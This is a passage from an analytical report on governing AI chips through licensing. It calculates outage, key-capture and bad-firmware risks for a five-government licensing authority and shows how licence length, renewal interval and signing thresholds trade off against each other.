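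Spare servers would prevent some outages. Nvidia already licenses some software through servers that customers can run in groups of up to nine, with another taking over if the main one fails, according to Nvidia's user guide. But all nine can share a software fault. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU License Server Release Notes* describe one, in a 2019 version of an earlier licence server, that stopped virtual machines from obtaining or renewing licences. Nvidia also warns that the current system refuses a licence if the clocks of the server and the customer's machine differ by more than 10 minutes, often because one missed a daylight-saving change. In the example, either fault would show up on the first day, and engineers would have until day 20 to fix it.

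#### Catching up

A repair on day 19 might still come too late for some chips. By then all one million are overdue. If the servers can sign only the usual 100,000 licences a day, they need ten days to clear the queue.

If the authority renews the chips closest to expiry first, no chip stops. If it answers requests in random order, about 405,000 chips stop for an average of three days before their turn comes. The authority could avoid this by sorting the queue by expiry date or by having enough spare capacity to renew all one million chips in a day.

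### Someone captures the keys

In the earlier example of five flexHEG approvers, each had an independent 5% chance a year of losing control of its key, which gave an attacker a 0.12% chance of getting at least three. Now add a 1% chance each year of one event that exposes all five keys together. The total is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

About nine-tenths of the risk now comes from the common event. For firmware and rules, which need four keys, almost all of the risk comes from that event, because the chance of four independent thefts is only 0.003%. An attacker with exactly three keys could license smuggled chips, while one with all five could also install his own firmware on every chip.

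Five separate key holders can still share a weakness. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, chose its five original key holders from different companies, industries and regions, according to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021). Any three can sign. But Sigstore's instructions for signing events have all five keep their keys on the same make of plug-in device, the YubiKey.

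In September 2024, Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) disclosed a flaw in a cryptographic library made by Infineon and used in older YubiKeys. Someone with specialised equipment and physical access to one of these devices could copy certain kinds of private key from it. The flaw also affected an older version of Yubico's hardware security module, so an authority that used both products could have had the same weakness in its portable keys and in the machines that signed licences. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on YubiKeys, on the grounds that updates can introduce new flaws, so owners could not repair the old ones.

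jku (2025), a Sigstore maintainer, raised the problem with colleagues in January of that year. jku believed that it affected "some or all" of the YubiKeys in the quorum but did not consider replacement urgent, since a thief would also need the holder's PIN. Replacing the keys was awkward because Sigstore's software might not handle a change of three or more at once. If Sigstore changed two at a time, it would need three rounds. Sigstore schedules two or three signing events a year, so three scheduled rounds would take eight months to a year from first to last.

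The YubiKey flaw was less serious than the common event in the calculation, which exposes every key at once. The flaw would make each theft more useful, but a thief would still have to get hold of three devices in different places. If a flaw like this raises each holder's risk from 5% to 20% in one year out of ten, the chance that a thief gets three keys is 5.8% in that year and averages about 0.7% a year over the ten years. That average is six times the original 0.12%.

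The computers that sign licences are a more likely source of an event that affects several governments at once. Sigstore, for example, keeps its keys for routine signatures in Google's cloud. If all five governments rented signing services from one cloud company, an intruder there, or a court with power over the company, might be able to use all five licence keys. The governments could reduce this risk by using different suppliers and keeping the firmware keys offline.

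### A bad update goes out

Suppose next that all four required signers approve firmware with a fault that stops chips from working. The authority releases it in stages, to 1% of the chips on day 0, 10% by day 3, half by day 7 and the rest on day 14. If the fault appears immediately, it stops 10,000 chips. The table shows how many chips have the faulty firmware when the first ones fail.

| Time from installation to failure | Chips with the bad firmware at the first failure |
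|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 5 days | 100,000 |
| 10 days | 500,000 |
| More than 14 days | 1,000,000 |

The authority might still save some of these chips. If the fault takes five days to appear, the first 10,000 chips stop on day 5, but the next 90,000 installed the firmware on day 3 and will run until day 8. That gives the authority three days to write and test a replacement, get four signatures and install it. If the code instead triggers on a set date after the release is complete, all one million chips stop together. The SolarWinds back door stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days, a delay that would give at least half of the one million chips time to install the firmware.

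If a technician needs 15 minutes to repair each chip by hand, repairing all one million would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. A thousand technicians would need more than six weeks. By then every licence would have run out, so many repaired chips would also need a new licence before they could start. Repairing only the first 10,000 chips would take 2,500 hours, or just over three days for 100 technicians.

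The 15 minutes per chip is a guess, and the time per server matters more because H100s are often installed eight to a server. If one 15-minute visit repaired all eight, the total would fall to 31,250 hours, or about 16 working years. Remote repair could save much more time, particularly if a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. If ownership of the million chips were similarly concentrated, five operations teams with a working recovery tool could repair most of them.

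If a firmware update permanently damaged the chips, they would have to be replaced. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it reached the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about 13 million of those were added that year, or 1.1 million a month. Replacing a million H100s would have taken almost a month of the world's production, which other buyers had already ordered.

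### The members fall out

Two of the five members can block any new firmware or rule, because the other three signatures are not enough to approve it. The chips keep working under the old rules, since three members can still renew licences. This deadlock may be tolerable if the dispute is about a stricter limit. But if a bad update had disabled the million chips, the same two could block the repair until they got what they wanted.

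If three members refuse to renew licences, chips stop working on the same schedule as in an outage, with none stopping for 20 days and then 100,000 more stopping each day. A member with few chips could hold out much longer than one with many, because it would lose less. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. If ownership of these one million chips were similar, a complete stop would idle at least 700,000 American-owned chips and about 50,000 Chinese-owned ones.

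Three members could also use the renewals against the other two. Each licence is for one chip, so the three could keep licensing their own chips and refuse the rest, and the other two would be too few to form a quorum. Aarne and Petrie's flexHEG extensions avoid this problem because they apply to an update rather than to individual chips. However, an authority that could only renew all the chips together could not refuse renewal to a single smuggler.

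#### What a baseline ruleset saves

The number of chips that would keep working under a baseline ruleset depends on what the chips are doing. Epoch AI thinks the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Suppose these five use 45% of the million chips, and use two-thirds of that share for research and training. If the baseline forbids only that work, 300,000 chips would stop and 700,000 would keep working.

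Over a 60-day refusal, the estate would lose 35 million chip-days without a baseline and 10.5 million with one. But the baseline would also let a refused owner who only wanted to run existing models keep running them.

The saving could shrink over time because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have about 80% within five years. If leading developers used 80% of the million chips, and still used two-thirds of those for research and training, the same baseline would keep only about 470,000 chips working.

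### Changing the numbers

Existing software licences vary widely in length. According to GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*, customers of its industrial software can choose licences of 7 to 54 days, with 21 as the default. Under Revenera's default *Renew Interval* setting, a program tries to renew its licence after 15% of the licence period, or about three days for a 21-day licence. Windows activation for large organisations lasts 180 days, and computers try to renew it every seven, according to Microsoft. If a computer goes the full 180 days without renewing, Microsoft allows a further 30 days of grace. Software companies can use long licences because an unlicensed copy of Windows does little harm.

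| Licence (L) | Renewal (r) | Outage every chip survives | Longest run after last renewal | Average run after a refusal | Licences signed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | 6.5 days | 1,000,000 |
| 21 days | 3 days | 18 days | 21 days | 19.5 days | 333,000 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days | 25 days | 100,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 days | 30 days | 15 days | 33,000 |
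| 180 days | 7 days | 173 days | 180 days | 176.5 days | 143,000 |

The authority should first decide how long an outage the chips must survive, then add the shortest practical renewal interval to get the licence length. If the chips must survive 20 days and can renew every three, a 23-day licence is enough. This is better than the starting choice of a 30-day licence renewed every 10 days, because an owner who is refused renewal can use the chips for up to a week less.

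With Petrie's firmware design, a chip may not have enough one-time bits for these renewals. Renewing every 10 days for five years would use 183 bits, and renewing every three days would use 609.

#### Different thresholds

A renewal threshold of three seems a sensible compromise. Requiring four members to sign licences would reduce the yearly risk of capture only from 1.1% to 1.0%, because the common event would remain, and it would allow two members, instead of three, to stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring only two would raise the risk to 3.2% and allow any two members to secretly license chips for themselves.

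Requiring four signatures for firmware has little effect on the risk of theft either. The stronger reason for it is political, since it prevents three governments from imposing a rule on the other two. Adding two members and requiring four of seven signatures for licences would bring the risk of capture to 1.02%. It would then take four members to block a renewal, which would help in a dispute but would not address the common event.

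#### Which assumptions matter most

For each result below, the first change has much more effect than the second.

| Starting result | Change in the assumptions | New result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% yearly chance that someone captures licensing | Common event half as likely | 0.6% |
| | Each holder's own risk halved | 1.0% |
| 10,000 chips with a bad update | Fault takes 10 days to appear instead of none | 500,000 |
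| | First stage covers 2% instead of 1% | 20,000 |
| 250,000 hours to repair the estate | 99% of chips recover automatically | 2,500 hours |
| | Technicians work twice as fast | 125,000 hours |
| 300,000 chips stopped in a long dispute | Baseline permits half as much work | 650,000 |
| | Developers' share of the estate falls from 45% to 40% | 267,000 |

The common event would matter less if the holders were careless, because independent thefts would then be more likely. The licence keys are online, so an estimated 5% yearly risk of theft for each key may be too low. If that risk were about 10.6%, independent thefts of three keys would be as likely as the common event.

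An authority can test some of these assumptions by timing a repair, or by switching off renewals on a few test chips and watching what happens. But it cannot learn much about the common event from its own history. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without an incident is 90%. If the yearly chance is 5%, it is still 60%. Ten years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the five keys are really separate, and inspectors would have to look directly for shared suppliers, software and staff.
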